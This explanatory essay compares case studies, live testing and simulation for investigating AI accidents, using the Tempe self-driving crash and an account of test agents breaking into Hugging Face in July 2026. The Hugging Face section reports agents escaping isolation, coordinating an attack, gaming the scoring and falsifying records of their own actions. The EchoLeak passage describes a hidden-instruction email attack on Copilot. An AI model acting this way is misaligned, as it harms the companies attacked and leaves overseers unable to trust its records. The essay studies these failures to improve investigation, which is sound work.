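# Studying AI accidents after the fact, by live testing and by simulation: what each method can show

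## What the three methods are and what makes a finding valid

AI systems drive taxis, answer medical questions and run commands on company computers, and they sometimes do damage. People can investigate why in broadly three ways. A retrospective case study uses records and testimony to reconstruct something that has already gone wrong. Live testing measures a system while it works with real users, roads, websites or patients. Simulation runs a system in an artificial setting where its actions have no outside effect. Each method has its own weak points, so a claim like "this agent is safe" or "accidents are rising" is hard to judge without knowing which method produced it.

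### Incidents, accidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it. An accident is an incident that nobody intended, such as a driverless car hitting a parked van. When a fraudster clones a voice to empty someone's bank account, that is an incident but not an accident, because the fraudster intended the harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

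The bodies that collect reports define these categories differently, and they disagree most about near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). It calls anything that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", and this includes near misses. An earlier OECD ranking gave near misses a separate level, but *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts dropped that level because it was too hard to determine objectively when an event had come close to causing harm. That is a fair reason, but the result puts a car that stopped an inch from a pedestrian in the same category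 as a poor training dataset that might one day cause harm.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, by contrast counts near harm as an incident, but only if something outside the system prevented the harm (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). It is near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Failures that stay inside testing normally don't qualify either. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses and place them late in a sequence: a flaw in the system, then the exposure of that flaw to an outside environment, then an event that either does harm or could have.

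Legislators have mostly written narrower definitions, since theirs trigger a duty to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", meaning harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 also mostly limits reporting to harm that has happened, with one exception. Even without such harm, a developer must report a frontier model (one of the most capable models) that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

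The meaning of "accident" also varies. In aviation and nuclear power, the word indicates severity and has little to do with intent. The international scale for nuclear events uses "incident" up to level 3 and "accident" from level 4. Perset and colleagues point out that "accident" can mislead in fields like cybersecurity, where an adversary often intends the harm. Both the OECD and the AI Incident Database include deliberate misuse under "incident", so their incident totals are not totals of accidents. An older coding scheme on the AI Incident Database site has one field for whether harm occurred and another for whether anyone intended it, so researchers can at least use it to separate out the accidents.

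### One deleted database, studied three ways

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on customers' machines. A customer asks the agent to clear out an old test environment. The agent finds a password in a configuration file, but the password also opens the live database, and the agent deletes two years of orders. Wei and Heim mention a real case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

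(The definitions already matter here. If an engineer notices and cuts the connection in time, the AI Incident Database has an incident and the OECD has a hazard. If the agent's own confirmation step blocks the command, the database's editors would usually record no incident at all.)

In a retrospective case study, an investigator examines an accident after it has happened. She reads the logs to see what the customer typed, which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what permissions it had. She asks the customer's engineer what he meant by "old". From this she reconstructs the order of events and proposes an explanation, perhaps that the agent was never told what the password gave access to. She has only the evidence the event left behind, so if a step is missing from the logs, she may never recover it.

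In live testing, the company decides what counts as an unwanted deletion, searches a month of real sessions, and finds 6 deletions in 200,000 sessions, or 0.03 per thousand. It could also switch on a confirmation step for a random half of sessions and compare the two halves. The drawback is that every failure it counts harms a real customer.

For a simulation, a tester builds a mock database of fake orders, leaves a similar password in a similar file, and gives the agent the same clean-up job 500 times. Because the orders are fake, nobody loses anything. She can hide the password, reword the request or swap the model, one at a time, and see how the agent's behavior changes. But she designed the whole scene, and may have chosen some details without noticing.

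Replay mixes these methods. A researcher starts a model from the recorded situation just before the real deletion and lets it act again, with its commands cut off from the outside world. The starting point is a real case, and everything after it is a simulation.

### Four questions a study may ask

*What happened, and why?* is the investigator's question. *How often does it happen?* is the one the company answers with its count. Somebody deciding whether to add a confirmation step needs a third: *what would happen if we changed something?* And somebody responsible for the whole product should also ask *what else could go wrong?*

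The "why" question is hard to answer. Andrew Gelman (2013), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, separates "What causes Y?" from "What might happen if we do X?". The fairly standard way to answer the second is to vary X and compare the results. On the first, the working paper *Why ask Why?* concedes that one cannot in general define the causes of a particular outcome, but it defends the search for causes as a way to generate hypotheses and check models. In the case of the deleted database, the orders would have survived if the stray password had not been there, if the customer had written a clearer request, or if the agent had been required to ask before deleting. In that sense the password, the unclear request and the missing check were all causes, and the logs give no basis for ranking them. An investigator who names one "root cause" is partly deciding which of them is most worth fixing.

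Editors at the AI Incident Database use a weaker test. Atherton and McGregor tell them to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. If so, the editors exclude the event. If not, they can conclude only that the system played an important part, and Atherton and McGregor warn against treating it as solely responsible. Even this test relies on a judgment about what would have happened, which nobody can check by rerunning the event.

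Knowing how often something happens doesn't tell anyone how to change it. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) distinguishes description, which summarises features of the world in numbers, from counterfactual prediction, which estimates what those features would be if the world had been different. (The third class of task is ordinary prediction, such as flagging the sessions most likely to end in a deletion.) The company could know its deletion rate exactly and still not know whether a confirmation step would lower it, because customers might click "yes" without reading.

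Answering the last question requires a list of possibilities. An agent with that password might also have emailed the orders to a stranger or overwritten the backups. Counting past deletions does not reveal these. The investigator might happen to notice that the same password opens the payroll system, and the tester might build a test around that, but neither can know that the list is complete.

### Exposure, or why a count is not a rate

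Exposure is how much a system is used, and so how many chances it has to fail. It can be measured in miles driven, conversations held or agent runs completed. Dividing failures by exposure gives a failure rate. A count of failures without exposure can't show whether one system is more dangerous than another, or whether a system is getting worse. If a company's accidents double while use of its product triples, its accident rate has fallen by a third.

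The choice of exposure can also flip a comparison. Here are two invented coding agents over one year:

| | Deletions | All sessions | Deletions per 1,000 sessions | Sessions with database access | Deletions per 1,000 of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 4,000,000 | 0.003 | 80,000 | 0.15 |
| Agent B | 3 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 90,000 | 0.033 |

A has four times as many incidents as B, but B's rate per session is ten times A's. Most of A's customers never give it access to a database. Among sessions where a deletion was possible, A's rate is about four and a half times B's. That rate, in the last column, is the useful one for a customer choosing an agent for database work, while the per-session rate is more useful for estimating the losses from an average session.

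Aviation has for decades been able to measure deaths against distance travelled. The AI Incident Database site notes that air travel fatalities have fallen 81-fold since 1970 "when normalized for passenger miles", and the number would be hard to interpret without that adjustment. Public tallies of AI incidents generally have no comparable measure of use. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that scans the world's news and uses language models to pick out about 30 incidents and hazards a day. Nobody supplies a figure for how much AI people used that day, so a rise in the count could mean that AI became more dangerous per use, that people used it more, or that news outlets covered AI incidents more. The OECD says the monitor probably catches only a subset of events, and the subset that reaches the news is unlikely to be random (selection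 bias).

The numerator, the number of incidents, is also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many separate deployments. The OECD's monitor attaches news articles to an event for only four days, so a later article will probably appear as a separate event. Editors at the AI Incident Database attach late articles to the existing record. Two counts for the same week can therefore differ even when the underlying events are the same.

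### Construct, internal and external validity

Researchers in psychology, medicine and economics have long used the term "validity" to classify the ways a study can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the usual scheme, by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, to experiments on people working with and without AI. The scheme needs little change to apply to studies of AI accidents.

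Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the company tracks unwanted data loss by counting commands that delete a table. That count misses an agent that leaves the table in place but overwrites every row with blanks, and it includes deletions that customers asked for. The mock database has a subtler version of the problem. If the tester has named it "demo" and filled it with customers called Test One and Test Two, an agent that deletes it may have correctly worked out that the data is disposable. In that case, the tester would be scoring a sensible decision as reckless. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treat coverage as a separate matter called content validity, which is whether a test covers the full scope of a capability or only part of it.

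Internal validity is whether a study supports its claim about what caused what in the cases it looked at. Suppose the company adds a confirmation step in March and deletions halve in April. The step may have caused the drop, but if the company also shipped a new model version in March, that may have caused it instead. Letting customers choose whether to switch the step on doesn't solve this, because those who do are probably more careful and had fewer deletions to begin with. Random assignment deals with both problems, as long as the company keeps the model version fixed during the trial. A study without internal validity can still describe what happened, but not why. The tester is better placed to show cause, because she can move the password and keep everything else the same. The investigator has one event and no comparison group, and must infer the cause from the sequence of events in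 the logs.

Chance is a separate problem, which the scheme covers under statistical conclusion validity. An agent that deletes the database in 6 of every thousand runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing the tester's 500 runs without a deletion. The company's live rate was 0.03 per thousand, two hundred times lower. At that rate she would need about 33,000 runs to expect a single deletion, so 500 runs of an ordinary task without a deletion provide very little evidence about rare failures.

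External validity is whether a finding holds for other systems, places and times. This is unusually hard to establish for AI because the systems change so fast. An investigation of last year's agent may describe a model that nobody runs any more, and a rate measured among professional programmers may not hold for hobbyists. The mock database is far smaller and tidier than a real one, and the agent may recognise that it is being tested and act differently (evaluation awareness). *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating any single study as information about one configuration, which seems right for accident research too.

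Better design can close only part of the gap between a mock-up and the real thing. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity when studying the most dangerous behaviours. For example, the most realistic test of whether an agent would wipe a hospital's patient records would give it access to real records, which no tester should do.

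## Investigating a single accident

A real accident happens under real conditions that no tester can responsibly create, but the investigator cannot rerun it. She has to draw conclusions from the traces it left and ask what those traces would look like if her explanation were wrong.

### From records to causes

The investigator secures the records first, because people responding to an accident often destroy the evidence of it. Engineers restart servers, change passwords and roll back software, and logs expire on schedule. For the deleted database, before the company ships a fix, she would copy the agent's session log, the configuration file and the database's list of commands, and note the exact model version. The agent's log and the database's list come from different programs, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either record alone.

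Next, the investigator builds a timeline, marking the source of each entry and any periods with no entries. The order of events alone can rule out an explanation. For example, if the agent sent the delete command before it opened the file containing a password, it did not get access by reading that file.

The investigator should propose causes only after this, and she should propose several. Social scientists who study single events such as wars and revolutions test rival explanations by process tracing. For each proposed cause, they work out what else they should find if it were true, then look for it. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts these tests by how strongly each result counts for or against an explanation. Suppose the proposed explanation is that the agent mistook the live database for the old test environment. If its written reasoning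 just before the deletion describes the database as live, the explanation is probably wrong. Van Evera calls this a "hoop test" because an explanation must pass it to remain plausible, but passing adds little support. A "smoking gun" is evidence that strongly supports an explanation if found but barely weakens it if missing. An example would be the agent writing "test environment found, removing tables" while connected to the live database. The absence of such a note would prove little, since agents often act without writing down a reason.

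Bayes' rule puts the same idea in numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of it if false)

Suppose the investigator starts at even odds that the agent was mistaken. She guesses that a line like "test environment found" would turn up in 60% of cases where the agent was mistaken and 3% of cases where it was not. Finding the line multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability that the agent was mistaken to about 95%. Not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.4, which lowers the probability to about 29%. Because the inputs are guesses, the 95% shouldn't be taken literally. The formula is more useful for spotting evidence that shouldn't change the odds. For example, a vaguely worded customer request is about as likely whether the agent was mistaken or careless, so it can't help her choose between the two, however prominent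 it is in the story.

After finding a cause that fits the evidence, the investigator asks whether the accident would have happened without it. This test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two files each held a working password, removing just one would not have kept the agent out. Testing each file separately would therefore identify neither as a cause, even though removing both would have saved the orders. The investigator can also test combinations, but their number grows quickly with the number of possible causes.

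### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with its own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate the companies involved, published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

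The board could reconstruct the last seconds closely because the car had recorded its own sensor data and a camera had filmed the operator. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other". With each change it stopped using the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency action to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The operator had been looking down at her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and braked after the car hit Herzberg.

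The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works) as contributing factors, and attributed these three failings to Uber's poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the testing.

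A fault tree is another way to list the causes of an accident. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s to analyse a missile system. The analyst writes the bad outcome at the top and works downwards, joining events with AND gates (every input must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). A simple tree for the Tempe crash has "car strikes pedestrian" over an AND gate with four inputs: a pedestrian is in the car's path, Uber's software does not brake in time, the operator does not brake in time, and the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking does not act. An OR gate below the second input would join the ways the software could fail.

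The tree makes the fourth input easier to notice than it is in a story about a distracted operator. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other. For the investigation, Volvo simulated the accident with its system left on. In 17 of 20 variants the car avoided Herzberg, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles per hour. This is about as good as evidence can get, after the fact, on whether the accident would have happened with the braking left on, though it comes from the braking system's manufacturer.

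Analysts can also use fault trees to calculate the probability of an accident, but the result can mislead if they wrongly treat failures as independent. When the inputs to an AND gate are independent, their probabilities are multiplied. Suppose software misses one hazard in 100 and an operator also misses one in 100. Multiplying gives one hazard in 10,000 that both miss. But an operator who has watched the software succeed for weeks may stop looking. If she misses half of the hazards that the software misses, both miss one in 200, fifty times as many. Analysts can include this dependence in the tree only if they have noticed it.

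Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) partly because of problems like this. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if no part breaks. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the model to past accidents. The analyst collects the basic events, then draws the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. In the Tempe case, the software controls the car, the operator supervises the software, Uber's managers supervise the operator, and state and federal officials supervise Uber. At each level, the analyst asks what the controller was responsible for, what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for flaws that run across levels,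 such as missing feedback or eroded safeguards, and recommends changes.

Different facts matter most in a CAST analysis. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It filmed its operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage, and it had no dedicated safety manager. The fault tree has a box labelled "operator does not brake", while the CAST analyst finds that managers had no working way to learn that operators were looking at their phones. A fault tree can help identify fixes such as a better alarm or a shorter delay, but CAST is more likely to lead to someone reviewing the footage.

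The safety board's own conclusion falls between the two. It assigned some responsibility to Uber's management and the state of Arizona but ranked them below the operator. The evidence does not clearly support that ranking, since the crash would not have happened unless the operator had looked away and the company had relied on her alone. Prosecutors made a similar distinction, charging the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company.

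In *Models and methods for collision analysis*, Stanton, Salmon, Walker and colleagues (2019) applied several accident analysis methods to this crash and compared them. This is useful because the accident is the same each time, so any difference in the causes identified must come from the method or the people using it. The comparison can't show which method is best, though, because analysts carry what they learned with one method into the next, and a longer list of causes is not necessarily better. To find out which method prevents more deaths, someone would have to follow companies that acted on different methods' recommendations and count their later accidents.

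### What an investigator needs from an AI agent

The Tempe investigators could examine sensor data, video and the car. An agent built on a language model leaves different traces, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, August 2025) sets out which of them an investigator needs. Its framework draws on accident research in aviation and sorts causes into three groups.

System factors are the agent's fixed features: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with excessive permissions, or a web page containing hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent responded to these factors, and they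 can occur at four stages. An agent adding payments to a website might overlook code that already exists (observation), misunderstand what a subscription is (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out the error handling (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these labels to suggest hypotheses and do not assume that agents think as people do.

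Each group requires its own evidence. The investigator needs timestamped activity logs covering the system prompt, the user's requests, outside material the agent read, its written reasoning, and its actions. She needs system documentation, including a log of changes between versions, and enough access to rerun the same version with the same settings. She also needs to know which tools the agent had, what they could do, what state they were in, and what errors they returned. Ezell and colleagues don't expect all of this in a first report, since much of it is private or commercially sensitive, but they want developers to keep it and provide it on request.

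The worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. The public record is consistent with two explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's request, or it may have recognised them as hostile and complied anyway. Logs of the model's reasoning might show which explanation is right, but outsiders don't have them, so they cannot judge whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the actual cause.

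Sometimes even the developer is unsure what caused an accident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the flattery when combined. This is a messier version of the problem of the two passwords, because an engineer who removes one change at a time may never find a single cause.

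Many of these records are also short-lived. According to the framework's 2025 account, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. If someone notices an accident six weeks after it happened, the log that would explain it may be gone. Even a surviving log can mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

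The Tempe accident shows a larger gap in the framework, whose list of causes leaves out a manager who cut the number of supervisors or never watched the footage. Sidhu and colleagues come closer to CAST because they also want investigators to have organisational records of design changes made after release, documented safeguards, the risks the company had decided to accept, and who approved what. Without those records, investigators will tend to find the causes in the agent, even if they have perfect agent logs.

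### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was an accident because no person intended it, although the agents took many deliberate steps. OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

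The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

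For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search finds agents that broke in but tends to miss those that planned, coordinated or stayed out. Using this sample to estimate the share of agents that joined the attack would give too high a figure, because agents that joined were more likely to be included.

To measure the problem, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and the two sides settled on an estimate that the sample held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler and broader rule, supplying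 transcripts from any agent in the test that had touched the main message board during the period. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

The investigators did much better with a fresh draw of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely agent, and could not trace one. METR concluded that the agents in the sample wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity, since many were missing a stretch or broke off early. The 100 messages support the first figure slightly less firmly than "well over" suggests, because finding 99 authors out of 100 is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share as low as about 94.5%. The check also starts from messages on the main board, so it cannot detect an agent that never wrote there, and the investigators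 did find some agents communicating elsewhere.

Still, this is the best feature of the study, because case studies seldom estimate how much of the event their records cover. The broader sample also changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in the records of their own actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

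The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators built the timeline by estimating them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. However, known times come in clusters, so the test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate.

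Process tracing helped clarify the agents' motive. METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, whereas early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the goal as stealing the test's solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, and they should then have lost interest if they only wanted the solutions. They carried on because they assumed, wrongly, in their written reasoning that a grader would also check how they had got the answers. A count of the agents' stated reasons supports METR's judgment less clearly. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scoring and 89 mentioned finding solutions, but an AI model assigned those labels and nobody had time to check them carefully.

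#### What the records could not settle

About 7% of the transcripts held falsified entries. This is a minimum, because the search missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified entries. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An air accident investigator can normally assume that nobody has deliberately altered the flight recorder's data. Here the subject of the investigation had a motive to alter the evidence and some ability to do so.

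Other evidence was lost before the investigators arrived. On 6 July, while containing an earlier problem, OpenAI replaced the internal system where agents had been leaving messages, erasing its contents. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date.

Nor could they rerun the main model. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. That left the "would it have happened without this?" questions mostly open. METR reports, for instance, that some 30 to 40% of the tasks in the test were impossible to complete as instructed, and that this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The explanation is plausible and the transcripts fit it. The direct check would be to give the same model only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheats, and nobody outside OpenAI could run it. (Anthropic has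 rerun incidents involving its own models.)

The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presented this reliance on AI as a paradox that will get worse as models get stronger. The investigators report that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had passed off a malicious change as routine, and the analysis did not plainly describe this as deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that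 the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved.

The investigators found no instance of the model lying to them, but admit they might have missed one. They could have partly checked for this, with little effort, by running another company's model over a random sample of the transcripts. Findings based on counting and tracing are less vulnerable to this problem than those based on summaries of what agents were thinking.

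#### Scope, redaction and independence

A month before publication METR had said what an investigation of this kind should have, and The Decoder summarised the list. The comparison is instructive:

| What METR asked for in July | What the August investigation had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only; no access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of message-board activity |
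| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Outside the scope |

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which it had added. The questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Its comments on several drafts led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone.

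Critics argued online that nobody in another industry would call this independent. They pointed out that OpenAI could cut the text and decline to invite the same people back. Some thought the investigators should have refused such narrow terms, or publicly withdrawn when they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the main period they studied.

METR had conceded part of this in advance. It depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. It took no payment, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text flags.

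Both sides seem partly right. There is fairly good evidence that the factual findings are sound, since the investigators complained about an incomplete sample, got a better one, and published unflattering results from it. But OpenAI's control did affect which questions anyone asked. Readers learned a lot about the agents but almost nothing about the decisions of the people running them, where a CAST analyst would expect to find the most useful causes. The safety board in the Tempe case also relied on companies for data and simulations, but it had legal powers to demand evidence and wrote its own conclusions. It also chose its own questions, so Uber could not have ruled its safety culture out of scope.

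Terms can differ between companies. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records that METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR was reviewing a risk report rather than an accident, but the same clause would suit an accident investigation.

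### Hindsight bias

Every investigator also knows the outcome of the accident. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, measured how knowing an outcome affects judgement. He gave students a short account of a little-known event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing about the result. He told the other groups that one of the four outcomes had happened, naming a different outcome to each group. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

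| Outcome | Average estimate with no result given | Average estimate when told this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students rated each outcome 15 to 23 percentage points more likely when told it had happened, even when it had not. Being told an outcome also changed which details in the account they thought had mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and in a third, to guess how other students without that knowledge had answered. Their estimates were still inflated in both. People could not disregard what they knew, and mostly did not notice that it had influenced them.

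*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant, Brockway and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate. Students judging a war from a paragraph also differ from professional investigators with a full record. But the second effect, on which details seem relevant, is worrying for anyone building a timeline. Uber's one-second delay looks reckless now that we know someone died, but it may have looked like a safety feature to engineers trying to stop a car from braking hard for no reason. And when OpenAI searched its transcripts for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", it was using knowledge of the outcome to decide what counted as evidence.

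Making people argue for a different outcome reduces hindsight bias more than telling them about it, which does little. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, found that people who had to explain how a study could have come out the other way showed less of the bias. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking for ten alternatives made it worse. People struggled to think of ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. Two or three serious alternatives are probably enough.

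Investigators also have procedural remedies. One is to ask, as Leveson does, why an action made sense at the time. Another is to add a column to the timeline for what each person could see at each moment, and to judge decisions only against that column. A stricter version is possible with AI agents because their transcripts are easy to cut. An investigator could cut each transcript off an hour before the attack, mix in transcripts from uneventful runs, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcome which agents are about to do something harmful. If the reviewers do no better than chance, the "warning signs" in the final report were visible only afterwards. This would test one part of the broader question of whether anyone could have foreseen the attack from evidence available before July.

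### What one case can prove

One well-recorded accident is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The July 2026 transcripts, for example, show that agents in separate test environments can organise themselves into a large joint attack without a person directing them, and no number of uneventful runs can change that. A good record also shows the order of the steps and the points at which a safeguard was missing or failed. Engineers can act on that without knowing how often the same sequence occurs, just as Uber should have looked at its own video whatever its crash rate.

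Investigators cannot use the same record to estimate how often a similar accident will happen. The Hugging Face case involved many agents, but the share that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Of the roughly 1,200 that used the board at any time, about 58% did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same test, and if that means at least 20,000, the share is under 4%. All three figures describe the same event, and choosing between them is again the problem of exposure.

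None of them can be used to estimate how likely the next test is to go the same way. The agents read one another's messages, took assignments from one another and joined partly because others had, so the 700 participants are far from 700 independent failures. For estimating how often a test leads to this kind of attack, the incident is closer to a single observation, and the investigators learned of it because it went wrong.

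## Finding patterns across collections of incident reports

To learn which kinds of AI accident recur, researchers need many cases described in the same terms. They mostly take these from public collections of incidents reported in the news. General collections include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, a repository called AIAAIC, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The people who run a collection decide where to look for reports, which reports describe the same event, whether the event counts as an AI incident, and how to label it. Each of these choices can change the patterns researchers find.

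### How a news story becomes a record

The AI Incident Database began with web searches. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant took search terms from links that two other people had gathered, then read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. Anyone can now submit a report for editors to review, but the editors also run their own searches, which produce clusters in the database. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that fake videos around Kosovo's election prompted a search of past local news, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

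The OECD's monitor adds about 30 records a day, nearly twenty times the AI Incident Database's rate of about 1.6 a day from May to July. It draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day involve AI. As the OECD describes it, a small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the monitor uses the majority label.

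Merging reports of the same event is difficult. Atherton and McGregor let the AI Incident Database's editors keep one record for a broad campaign and others for events within it, so some harm appears twice. The OECD's software compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones and uses a language model to judge whether any describe the same event. It is easy to find both wrongly merged events and duplicate records in *AIM*, the OECD monitor's public listing. One record from September 2026 combines the July attack on Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Two others, dated a day apart, appear to describe the same Anthropic report about misuse of its models.

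The collections also differ on what they include. Of the 16 records at the top of the OECD's list in mid-September 2026, eight were hazards, and six of those described only a warning, a debate or a military programme. In one, a bank's chief executive worried about job losses, and in another, two people argued about whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. The sample is small, but it shows that the monitor's total isn't a count of harmful events. The AI Incident Database requires a specific event, so its editors would not record either of these.

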